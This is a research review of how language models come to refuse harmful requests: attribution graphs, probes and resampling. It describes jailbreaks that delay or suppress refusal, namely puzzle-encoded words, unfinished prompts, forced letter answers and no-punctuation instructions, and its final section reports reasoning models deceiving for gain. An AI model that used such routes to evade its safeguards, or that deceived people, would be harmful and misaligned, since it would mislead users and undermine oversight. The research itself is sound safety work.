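In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build a replacement model that imitates part of the original but uses interpretable features instead of neurons. Its features are like those in Hanna and Mueller's garden-path experiments. Some are active on text about bombs, for example, and others at the start of a new sentence. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

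An attribution graph is a diagram of how the replacement model arrived at one token. Most nodes are features active somewhere in the text, and each arrow from a feature shows how strongly it raised or lowered another feature or the output. Researchers remove the weak nodes and group similar ones until a person can read the graph. The graph also has error nodes, which stand for whatever the replacement model failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them.

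The graph also takes the model's attention as given, so it includes the information that attention heads bring from earlier tokens but not the reasons they drew on those tokens. It is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

### From the first word to the refusal

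When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses at once. In the graph for the first word of that refusal, features for "bomb" and "make" together activate features for making a bomb. Those features activate others for harmful requests, which promote the refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a case in which the user encoded the word "bomb" in a letter puzzle instead of writing it out. The model began its response with the solution, gave a sentence of dangerous information, and then declined to go into detail.

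The model wrote the word "bomb" without first representing its meaning. Separate groups of features each promoted part of the spelling, and the graph did not show them combining into the concept of a bomb. Until the word was in the response, nothing activated the features for harmful requests.

Even then, the model did not refuse. Two features that might relate to harmful requests or refusals were active at that word, but only at about 30% and 10% of their maximum in the direct request. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model had not yet connected the bomb with the user's request for instructions. To test this, they artificially activated a feature for making a bomb at that word, at ten times the level it later reached on its own. The features for harmful requests became active, and the model could then refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the probability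 of a refusal from almost nothing to 6%, but never made it the most likely outcome.

*Mood Matters* (2026) reports a similar combined effect of grammar and meaning. Strengthening a feature for imperative grammar could trigger refusals by itself, but did so much more reliably when the prompt was harmful.

Claude's next words, "To make a bomb", restated the task. They activated the features for making a bomb at roughly 80% of their level in the direct request, so the information that normally leads to a refusal was now present. The model still had only about a 5% chance of beginning a refusal with the next word. One word later, about 30% of continuations avoided the specifics, for example by mentioning dangerous materials but declining to name them. After the model had named the first ingredient, it was very likely to continue the list until a full stop or a comma that ended the clause.

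The 5% and the 30% measure different things, since the 5% counts only refusals that start at the next word. Still, the chance of refusal was very low in the middle of the list and high again at the end of the sentence, so it clearly did not fall steadily with every word, as it would if commitment simply grew with length. By the end of the sentence, the response already contained harmful information, so the refusal limited the harm but did not fully prevent it.

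### What the new sentence changes

The refusal began with "However". In the graph for that word, features for harmful requests and features for new sentences together promoted it. Other refusal features suppressed "However" and promoted "I", which usually opens the model's refusals.

Lindsey and colleagues set the new-sentence features to zero in two ways. First they froze attention, so that every token drew on earlier tokens as before. The model mostly stopped writing "However" but still refused, more directly. Then they let attention change, and the model continued to comply. The new-sentence features therefore affect both how the model words a refusal and whether it refuses. They seem to affect whether it refuses by changing what the model attends to, which the graph leaves out.

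The researchers also told the model not to use punctuation. In the example they give, the model never refused and kept going past the point where it had previously stopped. They describe the attack as "somewhat more effective" with this instruction. The result fits the idea that full stops help the model change course, but the instruction also changed the prompt, which was sensitive to small changes. Replacing one word of the puzzle made the model highly likely to refuse before it gave any details.

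Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes the delay partly to grammatical coherence. On this account, features that favour finishing a sentence outweighed those that favour refusing, until the sentence was complete. Grammar in the strict sense can't be the whole explanation, because a sentence can turn into a refusal halfway through and still be grammatical, as some of the alternative continuations did. Such sentences are rare in ordinary text, though, because few writers abandon a list of ingredients after the first item.

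### A refusal of something the user had not asked for

Coherence can also push a response towards refusal. In *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) describe a related prompt that spelled the word out letter by letter. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it, but the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb. They then replaced "make" with "detect", which turned the request into a harmless question about safety. The model still refused, and wrote that it does not provide advice about creating explosives.

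In the graph for the word "creating", features for bombs combined with features for refusing. Chen and Lindsey suggest that once the model has written that it does not provide something, the rest of the sentence has to name something it would plausibly refuse, and making a bomb fits better than detecting one.

They tested this by pushing two groups of features, one at a time, to −10 times their normal activity.

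| Features suppressed | Activity of features for "making" | What the model declined to help with |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "bomb" | 1% of normal | Identifying or detecting specific people or groups |
| Assistant refusing | None | Bomb detection |

Without the bomb features, the model named something else that it does refuse. Without the refusing features, it correctly described the user's request, even though it doesn't normally refuse such requests. The sentence was still a refusal because the model had already written its opening words.

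These experiments explain the wording of the refusal better than its cause. When Chen and Lindsey traced what activated the features for harmful requests, they mostly reached error nodes. One bomb feature promoted those features, but it was more active on an ordinary question about detecting bombs, which the model answered. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the spelled-out word resembles attacks that the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence of this. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

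A response that begins as a refusal can also turn harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examines a coding model fine-tuned on harmful data. For nine of ten requests where the model's initial preference for refusal was middling, the response began as a refusal and then supplied harmful content. If coherence mainly constrains the current sentence, a sentence boundary should make it easier for the model to abandon a refusal as well as a harmful answer.

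In the first case, Claude behaved like speakers who keep talking briefly after noticing an error, though speakers may need that time to prepare a correction and a model does not. The second case is less like speech repair, because Claude misdescribed the request to match the words it had already written, whereas speakers replace words that don't match what they meant.

### Unfinished sentences in other models

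If models tend to finish a sentence before they refuse, an unfinished request should produce more harmful text than a complete one. Kim, Park and Choi (2025) tested this with 210 harmful questions in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models*. They replaced each question mark with a comma and added a few words that left the sentence open. The table gives the results for one such addition, as judged by another language model. The last column is calculated from the other two.

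| Model | Harmful text, no refusal (%) | Harmful text, then refusal (%) | Share of harmful responses that turned to refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 26 | 87 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12 | 30 | 71 |
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 32 | 21 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41 | 26 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 70 | 3 | 4 |

When given complete questions, each of these models produced harmful text at most 13% of the time. When given an unfinished question, the base model almost never switched to refusing, so the late refusals probably come from safety training.

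The delay was clearer when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse 1,000 harmful requests written as complete sentences. When they gave it unfinished requests, only 1% of its responses contained harmful text without a refusal, but in 42% a refusal followed the harmful text. A copy trained on unfinished requests almost never wrote harmful text. However, Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, found that this training mostly failed to carry over to requests left unfinished in other ways.

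Their 2026 experiments cover more models and nine kinds of added phrase. On average, 38.4% of responses to unfinished requests contained something harmful, compared with 26.4% for complete ones. These figures count any response that scored above 0 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, they fall to 25.0% and 13.8%, but the gap is almost unchanged.

Most refusals came after the unfinished sentence had ended. This is partly to be expected, because a refusal is usually its own sentence and has to start where another one ends. Comparing complete and unfinished requests avoids that problem, but the phrases added to make requests unfinished had different effects. Those that promised a method led to many harmful answers, while those that signalled a correction or a hypothetical case led to fewer than complete questions did. The meaning of the added words must therefore matter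 too.

Comparing responses with and without the chat template is a better test of the sentence boundary's effect, because without an assistant header the model continues the user's sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unfinished requests raised the rate of harmful responses by 25 points without the template but only 1.5 points with it, as would be expected if the header works like a sentence boundary. But in Qwen3-4B, the increase was 8 points without the template and 23 points with it, which the boundary explanation does not predict.

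Kim and colleagues also tried to control where sentences end. In the 2025 experiments, telling the models never to finish the sentence raised harmful responses from about 30% to 50% and reduced refusals from 45% to 27%. They then looked for neurons whose activity rises near the end of a sentence. Doubling the activity of these neurons produced more immediate refusals than cutting it to a quarter. Quadrupling it made the models write unrelated text.

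Kim and colleagues found that strengthening a second group of neurons, which favoured continuing, reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The group seems to suppress refusal in general, so its effect on unfinished sentences is weak evidence about the role of sentence endings.

### When only a letter fits

Multiple-choice questions give a model even less opportunity to refuse than the middle of a sentence does, because the expected next token is a single letter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) compared questions about hazardous knowledge with and without answer options. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even when it usually refused the same question in open form. The instruction to answer with a letter was the decisive part of the format.

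The researchers then switched off ten attention heads that promoted the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. This is direct evidence that producing the expected kind of token competes with refusing, though the effect was modest, and weaker in Qwen3-8B.

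Claude 3.5 Haiku responded differently to a similar constraint. In tests by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), reported in *Circuits Updates*, it answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

To find out why, they examined attention, drawing on a method that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* to fill the gap in the original graphs. In 93% of cases, features that mark a correct answer were still more active on the right option. But a refusal feature disrupted the attention that normally selects that option, and suppressing that feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. Refusal features can therefore change a response even where a word of refusal would not fit.

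### How far the evidence reaches

A sentence boundary might help because it makes a change of direction more natural, and because the model may also gather information there. Lindsey and colleagues saw signs of this gathering in other cases. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes were active at the line break before the second line, and altering them at other tokens had no effect. Features for harmful requests also often appeared at the line breaks after a user's message.

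However, the role of punctuation varies between models. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 could answer questions when only the full stops and question marks kept their hidden states in its later layers. Erasing those states instead made it perform very badly. The pattern was much less consistent in DeepSeek and Gemma. Not every punctuation mark affects refusal. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), removing the comma after a forced one-word opening made almost no difference, but changing only the whitespace before that word raised refusals of unsafe requests from 38.3% to 81.9%.

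Lindsey and colleagues get satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not that it is common. The interventions are good evidence that the new sentence helped Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse on that one prompt. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that several small open models have a similar tendency, although in their tests the user wrote the start of the sentence. The evidence for larger models is limited. GPT-4o's average harmfulness on the unfinished requests was between 0.017 and 0.041, depending on the added phrase, and safety restrictions prevented a full comparison with Claude.

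A more direct test would collect harmful responses that models begin unaided, resample from every token, and compare the chance of a refusal just after a full stop with the chance a few words earlier. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) resamples written reasoning only from the ends of sentences, so it cannot show whether those positions differ from positions within sentences.

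## What can be read from a model's internal states at each position

An attribution graph explains one word of one response. To compare thousands of responses position by position, researchers train probes on the hidden states. Their results appear to conflict. One group can partly predict a harmful response from its first token, while another finds that the latest token predicts harmfulness less well as the response gets longer. A third finds that probes can detect harm throughout a model's reasoning, but that almost nothing pushes the model towards a refusal until the reasoning ends.

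### How a probe works

Most probes are logistic regressions. For a hidden state h, the probe computes

P(harmful | h) = σ( w · h + b )

where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hidden state has only two numbers, and that w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. The state (1.2, 0.3) scores 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.83. The state (0.2, 0.6) scores −0.7, which gives 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe calls the first state harmful and the second harmless. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers.

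Researchers train the probe on hidden states with known labels. They adjust w and b to reduce the average loss, leaving the language model unchanged. The loss for each state is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. If both classifications in the example are correct, the losses are 0.18 and 0.40, so the second state has more influence on the next adjustment.

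Researchers then test the probe on examples they didn't use to train it. Accuracy is the share of examples it classifies correctly, which can mislead when harm is rare. The F1 score combines the share of flagged examples that are harmful with the share of harmful examples that the probe flags. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

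*COSMIC* (2025) uses a quicker method that needs no training. At each of the last five tokens before the response, it subtracts the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Each difference is a direction, and the further a hidden state points along it, the more it resembles those for harmful requests. Researchers can also add a direction to a model's hidden states (steering) or remove it (ablation).

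High scores on familiar data don't show what a probe has learned. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful requests were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data, apparently because they had learned surface patterns.

### At the end of the prompt

The last token before the response is an obvious place for a probe, because the model uses the hidden state there to choose the first token of the response. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes at this position in three models, using plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. Doda then tested the probes on new harmful requests, the same requests wrapped in the text of known attacks, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table gives the percentage of requests that each probe flagged as harmful.

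| Model | Plain harmful requests | Same requests inside attacks | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95.0 | 72.2 | 23.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.6 | 86.9 | 32.5 |
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct | 95.0 | 63.6 | 36.0 |

These probes first compress the hidden state to 64 numbers. Allowing 1,024 raised detection of the attacks only to 78.0% in Llama and lowered it to 55.7% in OLMo3, so the compression was not the main problem.

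Doda also ran the same probes on earlier tokens. In 279 of the attacks the probes had missed, Doda could locate the original harmful request within the prompt, and probing there detected all 279. The evidence of harmfulness seems to have been detectable while the model processed the request, but to have faded by the last token.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the probes also gave a high score to at least one token in every harmless request. In Llama, the scores for harmless requests averaged 0.998 at the highest-scoring token and 0.229 at the last token. A probe trained only on last tokens may produce meaningless scores at other positions.

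A further test avoids this problem. Doda fitted one statistical model to sequences of hidden states from plain harmful requests and another to sequences from harmless ones, then checked which model made a new sequence more likely. Neither model was fitted to any attacks, yet the method flagged 97 to 98% of them and only 6 to 15% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. Disguised requests therefore seem to leave evidence that a probe on the last token misses. However, all these labels describe the request, so they can't show whether the language model answered it.

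### Harmfulness and refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A probe that separates the two groups might therefore be detecting harm, an upcoming refusal, or a mixture of both.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. They write that researchers had often assumed the refusal direction also measured harmfulness.

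The main evidence in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* comes from steering. The researchers add a question to the request so that the model should reply "Certainly" if the request is harmful and "No" if it is harmless. A word that usually signals acceptance therefore indicates harm. When they steered along the harmfulness direction, models treated harmless requests as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. In the paper's online discussion, one of the researchers adds that without the two fixed answers, a model steered towards refusal may ignore the question and decline to reply.

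Harmfulness and refusal also appear at different positions. Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction, whereas researchers usually compute the refusal direction at the template tokens that follow. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions and reports that attacks suppress them before the response begins.

Readings at the end of the instruction may reflect its last token rather than its harmfulness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction at that position in 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the instruction's last token could explain the readings. The steering results are less likely to have this problem, because a direction that captured only the last token would be unlikely to change a model's judgement of harm.

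### After the first token

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on a model's hidden states just after the first token of a response to predict whether the finished response would be judged harmful. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B generated the responses to prompts from five safety test sets. Three larger models judged each response, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. The classifier selects the most informative values in each layer, averages those that vary together, and passes the result to a small neural network. On one test set, this did about five points better than using every value.

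On that test set, HarmEval, the classifier labeled 79.1% of Llama's responses correctly. A text classifier that read the first ten tokens got 60.5%, the same score as calling every response safe. On two other sets, S-Eval and WildJailbreak, the hidden-state classifier got 76.7% and 76.5%, compared with 62.9% and 71.6% for calling every response safe. The first token's hidden state therefore contains information about whether the response will be harmful, but far from enough to determine it.

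Qwen's scores are much higher, including 98.9% on HarmEval, but they are much weaker evidence than Llama's because Qwen rarely gave a harmful answer. All three judges agreed that a response was harmful for only nine of its 550 responses to that set. The published scores are consistent with a test of 94 responses in which only one was harmful and the classifier flagged that response and one harmless one.

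Wang and colleagues also applied the classifier to other positions without retraining it. It was less accurate just before the first token, which they take as a sign that choosing this token adds information. That would fit the view that H(t), the probability of a harmful outcome, often changes sharply at the first token. But the classifier was trained on states from one token later, so it would be fairer to compare it with one trained just before the first token. At later tokens, the original classifier stayed predictive in Llama but weakened in Qwen.

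Each prompt had only one response, so the classifier may mostly have learned which requests each model tends to answer. Some of its false alarms came from dangerous-sounding prompts that had received safe replies. A stricter test would sample many responses to the same request and check whether the classifier can tell which will be harmful.

### In the middle of a response

Two studies from 2024 had already followed such readings through a response. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, measured how closely the hidden state at each token aligned with a harmfulness direction. In one example, where Vicuna 13B refused a plain harmful question, the reading rose towards the end of the question, stayed high at the start of the refusal and then fell. In examples where an attack succeeded, the reading was lower at the end of the question.

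*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined cases in which a model first refuses and then complies. In an example from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the refusal signal was strong over the first few tokens and had faded by the time the model wrote harmful content. The signal is also strongest at the start of ordinary refusals, probably because a refusal needs only one apology, so the fading may not have caused the change to compliance.

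Zhang and colleagues moved from single examples to 33,000 conversations, a third of them harmful. They cut each response off at 500 tokens and recorded hidden states every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 training examples and 60,000 for validation. At each position they read the hidden state of the last token of the response so far and that of an assistant header token they inserted at that point.

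Probes on the inserted header were over 99.5% accurate in models from several families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss. Probes on the last token of the response were consistently worse. The header token that names the assistant's role often worked best, and any special token from the header was far better than a line break.

The claim that the last token becomes a worse guide to harmfulness as the response grows rests mainly on a visualisation of one layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Just after the prompt, harmful and harmless conversations overlapped. As the responses grew, the header states separated while the last-token states became more mixed. The visualisation reduces each hidden state from thousands of dimensions to two, so states that overlap in it may still be separable in the full hidden state. The evidence that the header is a better guide than the last token is stronger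 than the evidence that the last token gets steadily worse.

A likely reason for the header's advantage is that the two tokens' hidden states are used to predict different things. In the middle of a list, the last token's state has to help predict the next word, which may be a number or a preposition. At a header, the model has to begin a reply, and safety training has taught it to choose between answering and refusing at that point. The header's state can also draw on everything written so far through attention.

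Zhang and colleagues, however, created that state by inserting a header in the middle of a response, where none appears in ordinary generation. Their result shows that the earlier hidden states contain enough information to identify the harm. Developers can use this information to halt a response, but the model might not use it while writing.

*TrajGuard* (2026) reports that under attack, the hidden states drift steadily towards those typical of malicious text, with no sudden change at a single token. A probe that reads several ordinary tokens together may therefore detect a signal that is too weak to trust at any one of them.

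### While a model reasons

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked separately at recognising harm and moving towards a refusal. Each layer of a model updates the hidden state first through attention and then through an MLP, a small network that processes each token on its own. For recognition, they trained probes on these updates to separate harmful from harmless prompts. For refusal, they asked which words the hidden state favoured:

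refusal score = log( total probability of refusing words / total probability of complying words )

If the refusing words have a total probability of 0.09 and the complying ones 0.01, the score is log 9, or about 2.2. An update "writes" refusal to the extent that it raises this score. The researchers measured how much more an update raised the score for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

One study compared 18 pairs of models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, each pair being a base model and its version after chat and safety training. Harmfulness was already readable in the base models, and training did not make it systematically easier to read. But the MLPs contributed more to refusal after training in all 18 pairs, and the increase remained in the six pairs retested with identical input for both models. This suggests that safety training mainly teaches a model to act on a distinction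 it could already make, which fits the earlier evidence on shallow alignment.

The researchers then tracked the probes' AUC through the written reasoning of six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. AUC was high at the start of the model's turn, fell during the reasoning, and rose again just before the answer, staying above chance throughout. When the researchers shuffled the labels, AUC was close to 0.5, so the probes were not just fitting noise.

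Refusal had a different pattern. The MLPs wrote very little of it a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but the total they wrote jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the first word of the answer. With reasoning switched off, the median there was 13.94.

Part of this jump may come from how Weng and colleagues measured refusal. The words they used to represent refusing and complying, such as "I" and "Here", are ones that open a reply. A model rarely needs those words in the middle of its reasoning, even if it has already worked out that it should refuse. They repeated the measurement in two models with three other word lists and found a jump every time, but those lists also came from the openings of replies. The experiment is good evidence of where a model starts to put a refusal into words, but it does not show when the outcome is settled. Resampling from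 partial reasoning, as in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, can test that more directly.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, seem to have found the opposite, although the two studies' results for Qwen3 agree. They trained a logistic probe for refusal and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In several models that often comply with harmful requests, the predicted probability of refusal rose, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. Safer models, including the Qwen3 reasoning models, showed little or no drop, and in some the probability rose.

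Yin and colleagues trained their probe on harmful requests that received refusals and ordinary requests that received answers. The probe could have learned to recognise harmful topics, so a high reading during the reasoning does not prove that the model was on course to refuse.

The first word of the reasoning is also a poor predictor of whether the final output will be harmful. *First Token Matters* (2026) finds that words such as "Okay" and "Alright" become highly likely at this position in the model's later layers, whether the output is harmful or safe. An agreeable word there mostly marks the start of reasoning, whereas an agreeable opening to a reply makes a harmful answer more likely.

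### Why the results seem to conflict

These probes differed in their training labels and in the tokens they read. Some of the text came from the model under study and some from existing conversations.

| Study | What the labels describe | State read | Source of the text | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doda | Request | Last prompt token | User's prompt | Missed 13 to 36% of disguised harmful requests |
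| Wang and colleagues | Finished response | First response token | Model's own response | 76 to 79% accurate for Llama on three test sets |
| Zhang and colleagues | Conversation | Last response token | Existing conversations | Less accurate than the header |
| Zhang and colleagues | Conversation | Inserted header | Existing conversations | Over 99.5% accurate |
| Weng and colleagues | Request | Updates at six positions | Model's own reasoning | Harm readable throughout, least clearly during reasoning |
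| Yin and colleagues | Refused harmful or answered harmless request | Each reasoning token | Model's own reasoning | Refusal reading drops before the answer in less safe models |

The gap between 79% and 99.5% is the easiest to explain. Wang and colleagues tried to forecast text the model had not yet written, and H(t) limits how accurate any such forecast can be, whereas Zhang and colleagues tried to recognise harmful conversations, often with hundreds of tokens of the response already written.

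### From readable to decisive

A classifier can recognise harmful text without access to the model's internal states. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the responses already contained 500 tokens of harmful text, and Granite Guardian, a classifier that uses only the text, flagged between 95.6% and 99.6% of them, depending on the test set. A probe with similar accuracy may therefore be detecting harmful words already in the response, and its output need not indicate what the model will do next.

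A model can also represent harm without acting on it. Base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, yet Qi and colleagues found that they usually answer both. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that a probe on a header inserted in a DeepSeek model detected nearly all harmful responses, but the header often failed to make the model refuse. This is the clearest support so far for the prediction that a model can detect a problem separately from producing text.

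The size of a reading can also be a poor guide to whether an attack succeeds. Ball and colleagues found that attacks usually lowered the harmfulness reading, but the attacks that lowered it most were not the most successful. One attack on Qwen 14B worked on 97% of requests even though it seemed to lower the reading relatively little.

As with activation patching, researchers have to intervene to find out whether a model uses what a probe reads. They also need a control, because any disturbance may interrupt a harmful answer. Ball and colleagues computed a direction for each type of attack and subtracted it from the hidden states in cases where an attack had worked. For every direction they tried, the average success rate fell from 100% to below 14%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. The difference is large enough to show that the attack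 directions matter, but without the control their effect would have been overestimated.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the direction their classifier had learned, keeping the first token fixed and changing only its hidden state. Steering away from harm reduced harmful responses from 79.3% to 70.0%, while a random change reduced them to 74.4%, about half as much. These percentages are consistent with samples of around 30 responses, so a few answers could account for the difference. There is much better evidence that the classifier can forecast harmful responses than that this direction helps cause them.

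They also drew new first tokens for 25 requests that had led to harmful responses. The classifier found a low-risk alternative in 21 cases, and 17 of the final responses were safe. This is consistent with an early turning point, but sampling a new first token at random might also have made many of these responses safe, and the researchers don't report testing that.

Yin and colleagues have stronger causal evidence. They identified attention heads that lowered the refusal reading at the end of the reasoning, and ablating about 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. These heads clearly influence the outcome, regardless of what the probe used to find them was measuring.

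A direction can change an answer under steering even if the model normally makes little use of it. Weng and colleagues came closer to testing normal use by exchanging states between real prompts. They took the attention updates a model computed for a harmful request and inserted them just before the answer while the model processed a matching harmless request. If those updates carry the recognition of harm, the model should refuse the harmless request. They then repeated the exchange but restored the original MLP updates in later layers. The table gives the number of refusals for 100 harmless requests.

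| Model | Unchanged | Attention updates from harmful request | Original MLP updates restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |
| Gemma-4-12B, with reasoning | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 23 | 21 | 24 |

In the first three rows, information brought in by attention changed the answer, largely through the later MLPs. The opposite exchange also worked in Gemma without reasoning, raising compliance with harmful requests from 4 to 22 in 100. The exact route is less certain, because restoring randomly chosen MLP layers also removed between 30% and 84% of the effect on the refusal score. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) notes a similar limit in its own experiments, where changing a particular place in the model altered refusals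 but did not prove that the normal effect passes through the harm or refusal signal there.

With reasoning switched on, the same swap had almost no effect on the answers. The written reasoning may already have settled the outcome by that point. Alternatively, the outcome may still have been open, and changing one position may have had little effect because the model could still read hundreds of unaltered reasoning tokens when it began its answer.

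## Finding the turning point in reasoning models and in models that write out of order

Resampling can test whether a model's written reasoning has already determined the outcome by the time the model starts its answer. This is a more direct test than a probe because it estimates H(t), the probability of a harmful outcome after t tokens, from the model's own continuations.

### How to estimate H(t)

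Researchers keep the first t tokens of a response the model has written and have the model generate the rest again many times. They estimate H(t) as the share of finished responses judged harmful. Repeating this for other values of t shows how H(t) changes along the response. The model wrote the kept text itself, so the method avoids the main objection to prefill experiments.

The error of the estimate depends on the number of continuations, n:

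standard error = √( H × (1 − H) / n )

Suppose 15 of 50 continuations are harmful after one sentence and 32 of 50 after the next. The estimates are 0.30 and 0.64, with standard errors of about 0.065 and 0.068. The rise is 0.34, with a standard error of √(0.065² + 0.068²), or about 0.094, so its 95% confidence interval is about 0.16 to 0.52. H(t) almost certainly went up, but we can't be sure that it went up by 0.3. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many continuations.

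Showing that a response is committed takes even more continuations. If all 50 continuations are harmful, H(t) could still be as low as 0.94. To be 95% confident that H(t) is above 0.95, researchers need at least 59 continuations, all of them harmful.

Rios-Sialer uses the same procedure, which Bigelow and colleagues applied earlier, to estimate the average score of a model's continuations on any property a judge can score, such as toxicity. If the property is harmfulness, scored 0 or 1, this average is H(t). Rios-Sialer notes that resampling at every position of a long response would take too much compute, and suggests training a probe to predict the resampled values from hidden states.

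Rios-Sialer sampled 200 continuations from each of several openings to a love story about a nurse. When Claude 3.5 Haiku's story began with the nurse "and his partner", judges still read the nurse as female in about 12% of the stories. Some continuations introduced a new man and made the nurse a woman he knew. So even an explicit opening can leave a small chance of a different outcome.

Methods that need less compute measure something other than the turning point. *FORGE* (2026) scores the text written so far and marks the first position where toxicity passes a threshold, but toxicity may have become likely much earlier. The probability that a response will open with a refusal can also mislead when used alone. In the fine-tuned coding model from *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, this probability was between 0.6 and 0.9 for 68 harmful requests, yet 52 of the responses turned harmful.

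Sampling settings also change the result. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) looked at requests that models refuse when they always take the most probable token. At a temperature of 2, which makes unlikely tokens much more common, 43% of responses departed from the wording of that refusal within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening.

### Sentences that commit a model to deception

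Merrill and Srivastava applied resampling on a very large scale in May 2026, to deception. They put four reasoning models in five situations where deceiving someone pays:

- a card player who can lie about the cards just played
- a guide through a maze, paid for each instruction
- an investment adviser who earns the most commission on the worst product
- a car seller who knows about hidden defects
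- a job candidate who can invent a better offer

Nobody told the models to deceive. The researchers knew the true cards, defects and offers, so software could label nearly every outcome without human judgement.

They sampled several responses to each situation and, where both kinds occurred, kept one honest and one deceptive response. This gave 100,000 reasoning traces. Resampling after every sentence would have taken too much compute, so they first used a binary search to find a point in each deceptive trace where more than half of the continuations were deceptive. They then ran eight more rounds on the stretch where the share of deceptive continuations rose most. On average, they resampled each trace at 14 or 15 positions, with 50 continuations at each.

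To check that 50 continuations were enough, they compared smaller samples with 100 continuations from the same positions. The average difference was 0.103 with 10 continuations, 0.058 with 25 and 0.033 with 50. Because the smaller samples were drawn from the same 100, the true error at 50 is probably about 1.4 times larger than the measured 0.033. In traces with a jump of at least 0.3, they located the jump to within one sentence 94% of the time with 50 continuations and 74% of the time with 10.

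The table shows how many traces contained a jump of more than 0.3 towards the eventual outcome, and how far into the reasoning the first such jump came on average.

| Model | Deceptive traces with a jump (%) | Position (% of reasoning) | Honest traces with a jump (%) | Position (% of reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6 | 58.4 | 34.1 | 66.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2 | 66.5 | 21.2 | 67.0 |
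| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1 | 65.7 | 36.5 | 65.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.0 | 57.3 | 71.0 | 52.5 |

Few of these jumps are likely to be noise. A jump of 0.3 is about three standard errors, so chance alone would produce a jump that large in roughly 1 of every 700 comparisons, or in about 2% of traces. But when R1-Distill-Qwen-14B negotiated a job offer, only 2.0% of its deceptive traces had a jump, so noise could explain most of those.

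The average jump came more than halfway through the reasoning, but Merrill and Srivastava kept only situations in which the model had sometimes been honest and sometimes deceptive. They excluded situations in which the model always behaves the same way, where the outcome is settled before the first token. The late average is therefore weaker evidence against early commitment than it seems. It shows when the outcome is decided in situations that could go either way, but not how common those situations are.

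Human readers could usually recognise the turning point. Five people read each of 100 traces that ended in deception. When the text stopped just before the critical sentence, the majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases and called the rest unclear. With the sentence included, the majority predicted deception in 78.7%. Many continuations from just before the sentence were honest, so the model had not already decided to deceive before writing it.

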